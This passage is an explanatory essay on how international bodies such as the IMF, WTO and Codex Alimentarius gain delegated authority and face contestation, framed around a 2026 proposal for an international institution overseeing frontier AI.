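# How international bodies that govern new technologies gain authority and become contested, and what this means for a body overseeing frontier AI

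## Delegated authority, politicisation and contestation defined

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 political leaders asked the members of the United Nations to explore an international institution for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The institution could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model reaches a defined level of ability, called a capability threshold. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who launched the call with Finland's president, compared the institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency. States gave that agency, like several other bodies, power over a technology and then disputed how it used that power.

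The terms for describing this pattern come from political science and international law. Several also have looser everyday meanings, and scholars disagree about how to define the most basic one, authority.

### Authority, delegation and pooling

*The International Authority Database* (Zürn, Tokhi and Binder, 2021) treats authority as a right, recognised by others, to make decisions that bind them and judgments that they accept as competent. Recognition separates authority from force and from argument. A government that admits inspectors because it fears an air strike has been coerced, and one that admits them because it finds their reasons convincing has been persuaded. A government defers to authority when it admits them because they are the inspectors, whatever it thinks of the particular visit. *Liquid authority in global governance* (Krisch, 2017) takes this contrast from the philosopher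 Hannah Arendt and describes deference as a surrender of judgment.

Authority can also be narrow. Zürn (2020), in *On the role of contestations, the power of reflexive authority*, gives the example of a fitness instructor who has authority over the head of a big company on workouts but no say in how to run the company. International bodies are in a similar position towards states, which have far more money and arms. States show that they recognise a body's authority by founding it, joining it, keeping it in operation and assigning it particular tasks.

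Assigning those tasks is delegation. The states are the principals and the body is their agent, which acts for them with some discretion. Delegated authority is the power states give an international body to make decisions, findings or interpretations that others ought to heed. Under pooling, states keep the decision among themselves but make it jointly by vote, so it can bind a state that opposed it. In Resolution 1540, for instance, the 15 members of the UN Security Council obliged every UN member to pass domestic laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction, though the other members had no vote.

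Zürn, Tokhi and Binder score bodies from 1 to 9 by how little control each member state keeps over a decision. A score of 1 means every member state has a veto.

| Who decides | Unanimity | Qualified majority | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of all members | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Governing body of some members | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Independent body, such as a secretariat or court | 7 | 8 | 9 |

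Pooling increases from left to right along each row, and delegation roughly increases down each column. The summit of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, where all members must agree, is in the top left corner. The Executive Board of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which makes most decisions by qualified majority, is in the middle.

This ranking gives a score for autonomy. Zürn and colleagues add a score for bindingness, which is how far a body's acts narrow what states may choose to do. They put both on a scale from 0 to 1 and take the geometric mean:

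authority = √(autonomy × bindingness)

A body with an autonomy of 0.9 and a bindingness of 0.1 therefore scores 0.3, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.5. If either value is zero, the score is zero. This is because neither quality can make up for a lack of the other. Decisions by NATO, the Western military alliance, bind its members tightly, but all of them must consent to each one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, drafts its recommendations with considerable independence, but no state has to follow them. By this definition, neither body has much authority over states.

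The researchers scored 34 organisations this way, adding up seven functions for each and rescaling the total to run from 0 to 1. In 2010 the average was 0.27. The European Union scored 0.70 and the UN 0.62, while the Arab Maghreb Union scored zero.

### Kinds of power

Few bodies hold every kind of power, and the kinds differ in how much they ask of a state. For bodies that govern technologies five matter most:

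- Setting rules: the conference of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization can adopt conventions by qualified majority, although each convention binds a state only after that state has ratified it.
- Monitoring: the IMF may inspect on site, where weaker organisations can only collect the reports that states write about themselves. Verification belongs here. It means checking by inspection, measurement or data whether a party does what it has promised.
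- Licensing: the International Seabed Authority decides who may explore for minerals on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction.
- Making findings: the Dispute Settlement Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) settles whether a member has broken the trade rules.
- Enforcing: the African Union has the right to apply military sanctions to a member.

The database divides the field somewhat differently, into seven functions: agenda setting, rule making, monitoring, enforcement, evaluation of the organisation's own work, interpreting norms (who is right in a dispute) and generating knowledge (what the facts of a problem are). Licensing is not among them, and findings fall partly under interpreting norms and partly under generating knowledge.

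States have delegated much more authority for some of these functions than for others. Over the whole period to 2013, Zürn and colleagues found an average authority of 0.45 for agenda setting, 0.37 for interpreting norms and 0.32 for rule making, but only 0.17 for enforcement and 0.14 for monitoring. They had expected low scores for both enforcement and monitoring, but were somewhat surprised that monitoring scored lower, since sending inspectors seems less of an imposition than sending troops. Strong monitoring is still possible, as at least one organisation reached the maximum score of 1. The scores come from coding more than a thousand legal documents, so a right of inspection that is never used counts as much as one used every week.

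### Authority from a right to decide and authority from expertise

Political authority is the power to bind. For example, a court can oblige a government to comply with a judgment it thinks foolish. Epistemic authority is based on expertise and influences what people believe. People accept that a scientific panel knows the evidence better than they do, and they adjust their views, and perhaps their conduct, without any duty to do so. The two kinds of authority often occur together, as when states appoint experts to judge whether one of them has broken a rule.

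Scholars disagree about how far governments defer to expertise. Zürn holds that states defer to small organisations with few resources because both sides share a background of accepted knowledge and ways of reasoning. He calls this reflexive authority, in which the organisation makes requests more than demands and states can question each request. Vincent Pouliot doubts that states defer because an organisation knows better. He points to persistent moral disagreement and the lack of a common standard of knowledge, and thinks that hierarchy, often backed by coercion, matters as much. Zürn replies that governments dispute the requests but seldom the underlying knowledge. His reply seems more plausible for a settled science than for a field whose experts are divided.

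Sending (2017), in *Recognition and liquid authority*, notes that scholars have credited international actors with expert, moral, bureaucratic and delegated authority, in any combination. He objects that listing these types classifies authority without explaining it. The UN's departments for peacekeeping and for economic and social affairs are both bureaucracies with experts and a mandate, yet the first came to manage peacekeeping while the second has little part in governing the world economy. On his account, the difference must lie in who recognised each department and how the standards for recognition came about.

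Krisch draws a more radical conclusion from the same starting point. He argues that much of the literature models authority on a government that gives orders, and so looks mainly at a few bodies with strong legal powers, such as the Security Council, the WTO's dispute settlement and the International Criminal Court. If authority depends on deference, it comes in degrees, several bodies can share it, and nobody needs to have delegated it. Krisch calls such authority liquid. It has no fixed shape, its parts keep moving, and it is hard to tell where decisions are made. Most real arrangements fall somewhere on a scale between solid and liquid. In an earlier paper, *The structure of postnational authority*, Krisch (2015) named informality, multiplicity, dynamism and "substantive groundings" as the marks of the liquid end.

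His main example is timber, where the Forest Stewardship Council, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative and the Pan-European Forest Certification Council ran competing schemes for certifying sustainable forestry. Different groups recognised different schemes, and the balance between them kept shifting. Many producers, retailers and consumers deferred to a scheme because others recognised it, without ever having decided that it deserved this. A sawmill owner who thinks a standard pointless may still have to meet it if buyers want the label, even though the scheme has no formal power to require it.

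The disagreement with the database is partly about method. Zürn, Tokhi and Binder count formal rules because anyone can look them up and repeat the count, and because they think informal rules bind states less once interests collide. Krisch points out that formal powers can also overstate a body's authority, since it may hold impressive rights on paper that few recognise. The formal count is a fair record of what states have conceded, but it cannot show whether they then defer to the body.

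A treaty-based body is an organisation whose founding agreement binds states under international law. A non-treaty body rests on a political declaration, a resolution, a network of agencies or private law, with no founding treaty of its own. The database covers organisations that states created through a formal legal act and leaves out those that other organisations set up, so its figures are of little use for studying non-treaty bodies. Yet Zürn agrees with his critic Jan Aart Scholte that networks of agencies, private regulation and arrangements with many kinds of stakeholder have been the main areas of growth in the last two decades.

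### Legitimacy and politicisation

In the sociological sense, legitimacy is the belief that a body has the right to exercise its authority. Researchers can look for this belief in surveys and speeches. In the normative sense, legitimacy means that the body actually has that right, and whether it does is a matter for moral and political argument. A body can be legitimate in either sense without being legitimate in the other.

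A body can also have authority without legitimacy. According to Sending, *International authority and its politicization* (Zürn, Binder and Ecker-Ehrhardt, 2012) treats the two as separate layers of recognition. A government can accept that some agency has to inspect nuclear plants and that its findings count, and still think the present agency treats it unfairly.

Politicisation is the movement of an institution's decisions into open political dispute. Scholars usually break it down into three components:

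- Salience, or how much attention the public and the press pay to the institution.
- The range of actors who take a position on it, which may grow from a few officials to parties, firms, campaign groups and voters.
- Polarisation, or how far apart their positions are.

Each of the three can rise without the others. An accident can put an agency in the news even when everyone agrees about what it should do, and two delegations can disagree for years in a committee that no journalist attends. All three were present in the 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union, in which the Leave campaign called for Britain to "take back control" from EU institutions. Zürn, Binder and Ecker-Ehrhardt argue that growing authority is itself a cause of politicisation.

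In an older use of the word, diplomats accuse a technical body of being "politicised" when its meetings take up an extraneous quarrel, such as when a health assembly spends its session on a border war. The complaint implies that a body can keep technical work and politics apart. The scholarly term does not imply this, and it is not a criticism, since wider public argument about a powerful institution may well be healthy. A delegate who publicly denounces an agency as politicised is also adding to its politicisation in the scholarly sense.

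### Forms of contestation

Contestation covers acts that challenge a body's decisions, its procedures or its right to decide. Politicisation describes the state of a debate, and contestation describes what somebody does. From mild to severe, the common forms are:

1. Criticism, in which a government or another actor publicly disputes a decision or the way the body reached it.
2. Non-compliance, in which a state ignores a decision, or carries out only half of it, and stays a member.
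3. Budget pressure, in which a state withholds or delays its contribution, or ties it to conditions.
4. Blocked appointments, in which states refuse to agree on a new head, judge or board member, so that the body may become unable to act.
5. Opt-outs, in which a state uses a right to reject a particular rule while remaining a member.
6. Rival bodies, in which dissatisfied states build or favour another institution that does similar work.
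7. Withdrawal, in which a state leaves.

The order is rough. An opt-out ranks above non-compliance because it removes a state from a rule openly and permanently, even though an opt-out is usually lawful and non-compliance usually is not. Who acts also matters, since a large contributor that withholds its dues can do more damage than a small member that leaves.

Zürn cites research by Julia Morse and Robert Keohane which found that dissatisfied actors rarely leave an institution and more often try to set up a counter-institution. Some states do withdraw. The United States left the Paris climate agreement and the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade pact, in Donald Trump's first term, and the administration presented both departures as successes. States that never joined a body can also contest it. In 2018 John Bolton, then the US National Security Advisor, warned the International Criminal Court,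 of which the United States was not a member, not to come after the United States or its allies over the war in Afghanistan.

Zürn calls a challenge to an international institution reformist if it questions how the institution exercises its authority, and revisionist if it questions the authority itself. He considers rising powers such as China largely reformist, because they want to adapt international institutions to their needs. He says the same of opponents of free-market economic policy, who want to keep these institutions but change them. The authoritarian populists of the 2010s were revisionist in his terms, because they denied the need for any authority above the nation-state.

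The same act can be either kind of challenge. A government that stops paying may want a different budget or may want the body to close. To tell which, one has to look at the reasons it gives and what it would accept in return. One kind of challenge may also lead to the other. Zürn thinks that people who felt shut out by expert institutions, including international ones, became receptive to politicians who rejected international authority altogether, though he allows that this explanation may be partial or wrong.

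## Why international authority attracts opposition

International bodies may attract opposition because of the same powers that make them useful. In a 2012 article, Zürn and colleagues argued that international institutions have become politicised because their authority has grown, and that those with the most authority face the strongest challenges. They called this link the authority-politicisation nexus. Later researchers tested it against data on protests, newspaper coverage and budgets, and found partial support. Other explanations account for several important cases better.

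### How authority leads to dispute

The argument begins with governments that face a problem none of them can solve alone, such as a currency crisis that spreads across borders. They want a body that can coordinate them, which the theory calls a functional demand for cooperation. If every decision needs everyone's consent, one reluctant member can block it, so the governments agree to decide by majority (pooling) or leave some decisions to a secretariat or a court (delegation).

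As an international body gains authority, its choices start to matter to people inside the member states. *Authority, politicization, and alternative justifications* (Rauh and Zürn, 2019) gives the IMF as an example. Its founders wanted it to oversee fixed exchange rates and make short-term loans to countries that could not cover their foreign payments. From the 1980s it made longer loans, on condition that the borrower reformed its budget, privatised state companies and opened its markets. A farmer who loses a subsidy to such a condition has good reason to complain about the IMF as well as the government that took the loan.

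International bodies are usually justified on technical and legal grounds. The technical argument is that impartial experts run the body and everyone gains from cooperation. The legal argument is that each government consented. Both work well when the body has to convince only governments and each of them can refuse. They are weaker once the body can overrule a government or decide which groups lose from a reform. An economist may show that a loan programme raises national income, but a citizen can still ask why the poor should pay for it, or who elected the people who designed it. Critics therefore appeal to fairness and participation, which the technical argument hardly addresses.

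Rauh and Zürn claim that more authority makes public dispute more likely on average. Authority need not lead straight to protest, because groups need time to learn who now holds power and to organise, and a crisis or another event often sets off the dispute. This seems reasonable, but a claim about averages is hard to refute, since one powerful body without opponents would not disprove it.

In *A Theory of Global Governance* (2018), Zürn extends the argument from protesters to states. He traces opposition to two weaknesses in how international institutions justify themselves. They rely too heavily on expertise, and they give the strongest states privileges that are hard to justify to other states, such as the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Campaign groups and political parties respond by politicising an institution, while dissatisfied governments build alternatives,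 which Zürn calls counter-institutionalisation. Either response can lead to the institution's reform or decline.

Zürn assumes that states accept international authority because they recognise the limits of their own knowledge and power. Alexandros Tokhi, in Zeitschrift für Internationale Beziehungen's *Abstracts* (2020), finds it hard to imagine a dictator admitting such limits, and asks whether Zürn's theory applies only to states that can examine themselves critically.

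### Authority scores and visible opposition

To test the thesis, researchers need to measure authority separately from the opposition it is meant to explain. The International Authority Database does this by combining autonomy and bindingness into a single score. Liesbet Hooghe and Gary Marks led the other main project, the Measure of International Authority, which covers 76 organisations. It scores delegation and pooling separately for decisions on admitting members, setting budgets, amending treaties and making policy. Separate scores are useful because delegation and pooling may anger different states. A majority vote leaves some members on the losing side, but a powerful secretariat can also worry states that expect to win most votes.

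In the International Authority Database, international organisations' power to set agendas, make rules and settle disputes grew considerably between 1920 and 2013, but their power to monitor and enforce grew much less. Zürn and colleagues warn that growing authority may provoke strong resistance unless organisations become more accountable and transparent.

However, a higher score does not always mean more visible opposition. In 2010 the Andean Community, a bloc of South American states, scored 0.55 and the IMF 0.54, yet only the IMF became a target of protest around the world. The International Coffee Organization and the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization both scored well above the median of 0.25, and few people outside those industries have heard of them. NATO was in the lowest quarter but faced sustained public criticism after deciding to intervene in Libya in 2011. Opposition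 seems to depend at least as much on whom a decision affects, and how badly, as on how much formal power the body has.

### Evidence from protests

Rauh and Zürn traced the steps of the argument in four economic institutions between 1992 and 2012. The IMF, the WTO and the World Bank had considerable authority. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) had little, because its main decision-making body acted by consensus and could only make recommendations.

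They counted protests from reports in more than 60 news outlets, most of them domestic. To measure how much of the protesters' arguments reached the people who run and defend these institutions, they also collected 128,853 newspaper articles that mentioned at least one of the four. Most came from the *Financial Times*, the *New York Times* and the *Straits Times*, which they took to reflect debate among economic elites. The rest came from the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, for comparison. A program searched the sentences around each mention for campaign groups, using a list of more than 25,000 organisations. It also searched for phrases about growth and efficiency, fairness, or participation.

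By this count NAFTA met hardly any protest. Protests against the other three surged in 1999, when demonstrators gathered against a WTO conference in Seattle, and their average level remained higher than before. Campaign groups appeared in only 1.2 to 2.9 per cent of the articles on each institution, and a few rich Western groups such as Oxfam and Greenpeace dominated. The share of articles mentioning campaign groups almost doubled in the years of heavy protest. Arguments about fairness also became more common, and for a time they appeared in about half of the articles that contained any of the phrases. Arguments about participation remained rare.

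Rauh and Zürn then estimated the strength of each link in standard deviations, a measure of how widely values usually spread around their average:

- One standard deviation more authority went with 0.48 more protest.
- One standard deviation more protest went with 0.33 more mentions of campaign groups in the elite newspapers.
- One standard deviation more of those mentions went with 0.51 more arguments about fairness and participation.

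The strength of the whole chain is the product of its links:

0.48 × 0.33 × 0.51 ≈ 0.08

The combined effect is statistically significant but small. If an institution had much more authority, only slightly more of its critics' arguments would appear in the elite press by this route.

The data are also limited. The 80 observations cover each institution in each year, but each institution's authority barely changed over the period, so the evidence for the first link is in effect a comparison of four institutions. Any other difference between NAFTA and the IMF could produce the same pattern, including size, since NAFTA had three members and the IMF has nearly all the world's states. The relationships also became less robust when Rauh and Zürn left NAFTA out. They reasonably call their study a plausibility probe.

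The timing also complicates the link between authority and opposition. The IMF and the World Bank gained most of their authority in the 1980s, a decade or more before the protests peaked. Rauh and Zürn expect such delays, since groups need time to organise. But the protests also followed the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, in which the IMF imposed painful conditions on several countries. Those conditions would have angered people however long the IMF had held its formal powers.

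### Evidence from legitimacy crises

Sommerer, Agné and colleagues, in *Global Legitimacy Crises*, studied 32 international organisations, half of them global and half regional, between 1985 and 2020. They found that legitimacy crises came in waves for particular organisations but showed no overall upward trend. They define a legitimacy crisis as a period in which a relevant group of people think that an institution rules wrongly and criticise it with unusual intensity. They identified these periods from public statements and protests reported by international news agencies. The result is evidence against the simplest version of the thesis that growing authority causes opposition, although a measure of peaks can miss a slow rise in ordinary criticism.

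Sommerer and colleagues also looked at organisations' budgets and staff, formal powers, and number of decisions, and found that more often than not an organisation became stronger after a legitimacy crisis. This is evidence against the conventional view that a body without legitimacy loses money and cooperation, and has to fall back on pressure or bribery. The World Bank's budget grew almost in a straight line over three decades, despite the protests around 2000. The World Health Organization's (WHO) budget, however, stagnated after a crisis in the 1990s.

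Their explanation is that a crisis can prompt officials to correct mistakes and lead supporters who had taken the organisation for granted to defend it. They expect this mostly where the critics have an interest in keeping the organisation, as its own members usually do. They expect a crisis driven by people who want to abolish it to do more harm. The World Bank's smooth growth shows that a body can be the target of mass protest without losing any of its resources, but not that criticism helped, since the growth is just as consistent with the crisis having had no effect.

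### Other explanations for the opposition

Many scholars of international relations think the main threat to existing institutions comes from shifts of power between states. China and India were poor when the rules of the IMF and the World Bank took shape, and as they grew they wanted more votes and different rules. If these scholars are right, opposition should come mainly from rising states. Rauh and Zürn reply that much of it has come from within the rich democracies that built these institutions, where a shift in world power would not by itself turn citizens against them. The protesters in Seattle and the British voters who chose to leave the European Union support their argument. But neither example does much to explain why China wanted a larger say, and each explanation may well be true of different opponents.

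Economic losses are another explanation for opposition. A worker whose factory closes because of cheap imports has reason to oppose the trade agreement responsible, whether or not it created a powerful institution. Rauh and Zürn treat NAFTA as their example of an institution with little authority and little protest, and note that opponents were active mainly before it came into force. But American politicians kept attacking it for more than two decades, and Donald Trump campaigned against it in 2016 and replaced it in 2020. Sommerer and colleagues also record a legitimacy crisis for NAFTA in 2004. Since the agreement delegated so little authority, the losses people blamed on it probably explain this hostility better than its authority does.

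States are more likely to leave an international organisation when their preferences have moved away from those of the other members, and when other states have left before them. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas found this in *Hello, goodbye* (2019), using the membership records of 493 organisations since 1945. The records showed about 200 withdrawals, or roughly three a year in total. Nationalism in the departing state was not the main driver, although newspapers usually attribute withdrawals to domestic populism. Most of these withdrawals predate the populist governments of the late 2010s, so nationalism may have become more important since then.

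An international body may also attract opposition because it exceeds its mandate. The United States accused the WTO's Appellate Body, which heard appeals in trade disputes, of imposing obligations that members had never accepted. It blocked new appointments until, in December 2019, too few judges were left to hear a case. The Obama administration had already opposed the reappointment of individual judges in 2011 and 2016, so populism alone cannot explain the conflict.

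Overreach is hard to separate from authority as a cause of opposition, because only a body with significant powers can exceed them in a way that matters. If overreach was the problem, a court that kept strictly to the agreed text should satisfy its critics, but if the problem was that an international court could rule against the United States at all, even a very cautious court would have met resistance. American governments have complained about both. To test the two explanations, the members would have to agree on a narrower court and see whether the United States accepted it.

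### Moving to another institution

In *Contested multilateralism* (2014), Morse and Keohane gave that name to cases in which states, international organisations or other actors use one multilateral institution to challenge the rules or practices of another. Challengers sometimes take an issue to an existing institution that suits them better, which Morse and Keohane call regime shifting. If no suitable institution exists, they may found one, which is called competitive regime creation.

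Governments that cannot change an international body to their satisfaction sometimes create another one. Germany and several other governments thought that the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries had founded after the 1973 oil crisis, favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power. When they could not change its direction enough, they led the founding of the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched a few years later, is another example. China had pressed for more votes in the IMF, and the US Congress took five years to approve a reform that gave it some.

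Both disputes involved governments that wanted more international cooperation, but on different terms. Contested multilateralism therefore differs from withdrawal and is hard to read as a rejection of international authority. It still creates problems for the older body. Once a credible alternative exists, members can threaten to use it instead, and one institution's decisions may conflict with another's rules.

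Such a move also requires resources. Founding a bank takes a lot of capital, and a new standard has little effect unless enough countries use it. Small states can seldom do either alone, and without a coalition they are left with criticism, non-compliance or exit.

### Whether opposition makes institutions more democratic

Some scholars see politicisation as a chance to make international institutions more democratic. People in different countries start to argue about the same decisions and may come to see themselves as one political community. Institutions under pressure then have to justify their procedures as well as their results, and open those procedures to people outside government. Rauh and Zürn argue that campaign groups pass protesters' demands for fairness and participation on to officials, who can calm the dispute by permanently adopting them.

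Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl (2020), in *Zwischen Hoffen und Bangen* ("between hope and fear"), agree that authority leads to politicisation, but doubt that democracy follows. They distinguish disputes about policy, such as whether the WTO should pursue a different trade policy, from disputes about the institution itself, such as whether the WTO should decide trade questions at all.

Disputes nearly always start with a policy. Voters who dislike a national law can vote for another party, but most international organisations offer no comparable way to change a policy, so frustrated people turn against the organisation itself. Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl illustrate this with rules on car seats. When a national government gets such rules wrong, people criticise the rules, but when the European Union does, many also object to its having the power to make them.

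Opponents of an international institution can ask for democracy in two different ways. Some, whom Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl call cosmopolitans, want to make the institution itself more democratic, while others, the communitarians, want to return its powers to the nation-state. Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl argue that communitarians have a systematic advantage in mobilising people. This is plausible, since national parties, parliaments and loyalties already exist, while campaigners for a more democratic WTO have to explain what it would look like.

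For governments that still want international cooperation, an open transfer of authority may now fail in a parliament or a referendum, so they are tempted to use less visible routes, such as emergency measures during a crisis. Doing so confirms what the communitarians have been saying, and opposition grows further. Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl expect institutions to become less democratic in the short and medium term, and think that states may eventually take some powers back.

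Their main example is the eurozone during its debt crisis. In 2012 the European Central Bank announced it was ready to buy the bonds of troubled governments that accepted economic reforms. This gave it great influence over national policy, although no amendment to the EU treaties had assigned it a new role. According to the University of Jena's *The Politics of IO Authority Transfers*, the same two scholars found in a 2024 article that formal transfers of authority by treaty have come to a standstill, while informal transfers, such as the central bank's, and unilateral withdrawals, such as Brexit, are increasing.

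Rauh and Zürn's newspaper data fit this pessimistic view. After protests and campaign groups faded, arguments about fairness and participation became less common in the elite press, and the old technical justification returned. Mentions of campaign groups and arguments about fairness were more common in the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* for almost the whole period. If elites listen to an objection only during protests, it will probably return in a less friendly form.

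But Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl accept that many organisations responded to politicisation by adding democratic elements to their technical justifications. In the same issue of Zeitschrift für Internationale Beziehungen, Gisela Hirschmann describes four possible responses: inertia, hunkering down, adaptation and resilience. Good publicity may also quieten critics without giving them any say. In another article there, Matthias Ecker-Ehrhardt shows that when the UN used public communication to defend itself over sexual abuse by peacekeepers, it substantially affected news coverage worldwide.

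Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl's account of a vicious circle is also most convincing for the European Union, which has far more authority than most other organisations. But their practical conclusion does not depend on every institution following the same path. They argue that states should stop transferring authority first and adding democratic controls later, because the opposition that builds in the meantime makes those controls harder to introduce.

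### The Codex Alimentarius before and after 1995

Most tests of the thesis compare institutions that differ in many ways besides their authority. The Codex Alimentarius Commission lets researchers compare a single institution at different times. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the WHO set it up in the early 1960s to write international food standards, such as how much of a veterinary drug may remain in meat. The standards were voluntary, so governments could ignore them without legal consequence.

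This changed on 1 January 1995, when the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health came into force. The agreement treats a national food safety rule as lawful if it conforms to a Codex standard. A country may set a stricter rule, but it must justify the rule with a scientific risk assessment. If it loses a dispute over the rule and keeps it, the WTO can allow the complaining country to raise tariffs on its goods.

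Codex therefore gained power without any change to its voting rules. In the terms of the International Authority Database, its autonomy stayed the same, since members could already adopt a standard by simple majority. Its bindingness rose because another treaty had attached consequences to its standards. The change would not appear in the database, which excludes bodies created by other organisations.

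The first major dispute under the new rules was about growth hormones in beef. American farmers used them and the European Community had banned them. In July 1995 the United States and its allies put limits for hormone residues to a vote in Codex and won 33 to 29, with 7 abstentions. The limits implied that beef with residues below them was safe to eat. The United States and Canada then challenged the European ban at the WTO.

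The vote on a voluntary Codex standard became part of a trade conflict. In 1998 the Appellate Body ruled that the ban did not rest on an adequate risk assessment. It also rejected an earlier finding that national rules must conform to Codex standards, so countries could still choose a higher level of protection if they could justify it scientifically. The Europeans kept the ban, and in 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to impose retaliatory tariffs on about $117 million of trade a year.

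The vote on ractopamine in 2012 was even closer. Farmers in the United States and elsewhere feed this drug to pigs and cattle to produce leaner meat, but the European Union, China and Russia did not allow it. After years of deadlock, Codex adopted limits by 69 votes to 67, with 7 abstentions. The European Union kept its ban and said the vote would not change its position.

In 2003 Codex adopted principles for assessing the safety of foods made from genetically modified crops, but its members argued about labelling these foods for around two decades. In 2011 they settled for a text that mainly collected existing guidance and left countries free to take different approaches.

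Meanwhile the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO that the European Community had stopped approving new genetically modified crops. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that a general moratorium between 1999 and 2003 had caused undue delay, and that bans in several European countries lacked a proper risk assessment. It did not decide whether the crops were safe. The Community had asked the panel to take account of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a UN treaty from 2000 that gives more weight to precaution. The panel declined, partly because the complaining countries were not parties to the treaty. Supporters of precaution had found a more favourable institution, much as Morse and Keohane would expect, but the protocol did not help them inside the WTO.

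This looks like strong evidence that authority causes opposition. The standards acquired legal force, and a vote split the members within months. A 2005 study of Codex negotiations by Frode Veggeland and Svein Ole Borgen also found that the link to the WTO had made governments more concerned with their trade interests there. Delegates have much more reason to fight over a recommendation if an opponent can use it in a legal dispute than if their government can ignore it.

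The history before 1995 makes the causal claim less certain. Europe banned imports of hormone-treated beef in 1989, and the United States responded with tariffs. In 1991 a majority in Codex rejected the hormone limits, so the subject was already divisive while standards were still voluntary. But governments were then negotiating the new trade rules and could guess that Codex would soon matter more. The 1991 vote may therefore have been a response to the expected change, or the dispute may have arisen independently of it.

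Two other events in 1996 would have made food standards more controversial even if the WTO had never mentioned Codex. The British government announced a probable link between mad cow disease and a fatal illness in humans, which damaged European trust in food regulators. Farmers also began to grow genetically modified crops on a large scale.

The best evidence on this may come from the standards that no one contested. The 1995 agreement raised the legal status of food safety standards in general, but it did not create conflict over the uncontroversial ones, and Codex went on adopting most standards by consensus. Votes became bitter where large exports were at stake and where citizens disagreed about how to produce food. Greater authority probably turned these existing conflicts into fights over Codex itself, because winning there had become worth more.

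The European Community was outvoted on hormones, but instead of trying to leave Codex, it joined as a full member in 2003, alongside its own member states. Members also agreed to vote only after serious efforts to reach consensus had failed. In Zürn's terms, this was reformist opposition, from governments that wanted more influence over Codex's decisions because they had become important.

### The American withdrawals of January 2026

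On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them connected with the UN. The order followed a review of American memberships that he had requested in February 2025, and was in addition to the American exit from the WHO. The administration described the bodies as wasteful, badly run or hostile to American interests and sovereignty. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found some 200 withdrawals worldwide over seven decades, so a single order on this scale is highly unusual, although some of its targets are forums or UN offices that would not count as organisations in their data.

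Few of the bodies on the list can bind the United States, which suggests that opposition does not simply follow authority. Many work on climate, energy and the environment, including the International Renewable Energy Agency and the IPCC. Others deal with women's rights, population or development. The International Cotton Advisory Committee and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group mainly collect statistics and bring governments together to discuss a commodity.

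The order did not mention the IMF, the WTO or the Security Council, which have much more authority. The United States has a veto in the Security Council and enough votes in the IMF to block major decisions, so it would lose a lot by leaving either. At the WTO, it had already disabled the part it objected to most. It loses very little by leaving a statistical committee. Withdrawals are therefore a poor measure of how much a government resents a body's authority, because powerful states often have the most to lose by leaving the most authoritative bodies.

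The climate bodies on the list arguably support the thesis. The UN climate convention is the basis for the Paris Agreement, and the IPCC's findings influence laws and courts even though they are not binding, so both institutions have authority in Krisch's looser sense. But even in this sense, the thesis fits perhaps a quarter of the list, and it does not fit bodies such as the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Differences in preferences, which von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found to be important in earlier withdrawals, explain more of the list. The administration rejected the goals of many of these bodies and saw little value in the rest.

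The Food and Agriculture Organization was not on the list either. Its members are entitled to a seat in Codex, so the United States could leave the WHO and still vote on the food standards that its exporters rely on in trade disputes.

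## How delegation is justified and how it is challenged

A government that lets an international body decide something gives up some freedom of action and has to explain to its parliament and voters why this is worthwhile. Supporters of delegation argue that states benefit from it or that they consented to it. Critics answer that international bodies cannot be democratic, that national constitutions forbid the transfer of authority, or that powerful states, industries or experts end up in charge.

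The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a useful test of most of these arguments. It commits governments to phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, now including methyl bromide, a pesticide used on strawberries, tomatoes and other crops. The parties could not agree in advance on which uses to exempt, so the treaty lets them decide together, at annual meetings, how much methyl bromide each country may still produce or import for "critical uses".

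### What states gain by delegating

In *Delegation under anarchy*, Hawkins, Lake and colleagues (2006) ask why states use an international agent when they could act alone or cooperate directly. They stress that states can take back the authority they grant. They and other scholars identify four main benefits of delegation.

The first justification for delegation is credible commitment. A government may sincerely promise to phase out a profitable chemical and then be tempted to delay before an election. Other governments know this and hesitate to make sacrifices of their own. If an outside body judges whether each government has complied, each has more to lose by breaking its promise, and the others have more reason to trust it.

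Delegation also gives states access to expertise. Few governments can afford specialists on every pesticide or disease, but one agency can do the work for all of them. Delegation makes bargaining easier too, since states can agree on a general aim and leave the details for later. Without the procedure for critical uses, the parties to the Montreal Protocol might have had to settle every exemption before agreeing to any ban on methyl bromide.

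Finally, an international body can supply neutral information. An accusation of cheating is easier to believe when it comes from inspectors with no stake in the dispute than when it comes from a rival government.

These benefits call for different kinds of agent, as the political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued in *Two logics of delegation* (2001). A government that wants to save time should pick an agent that shares its aims and supervise it closely, but a government that wants others to believe its promises needs something more like a trustee, who will sometimes refuse its requests. For example, a central bank that cut interest rates whenever ministers asked would not make their promise to fight inflation any more believable.

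Majone also thought that independent agencies were suited to decisions that could make everyone better off, such as safety rules, and that elected politicians should decide who gains at whose expense. This division is hard to apply. The methyl bromide exemption for 2005 looked technical, but it helped farmers and exposed other people to a risk. An American environmental group's expert estimated that it would cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer.

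### Whether state consent is enough

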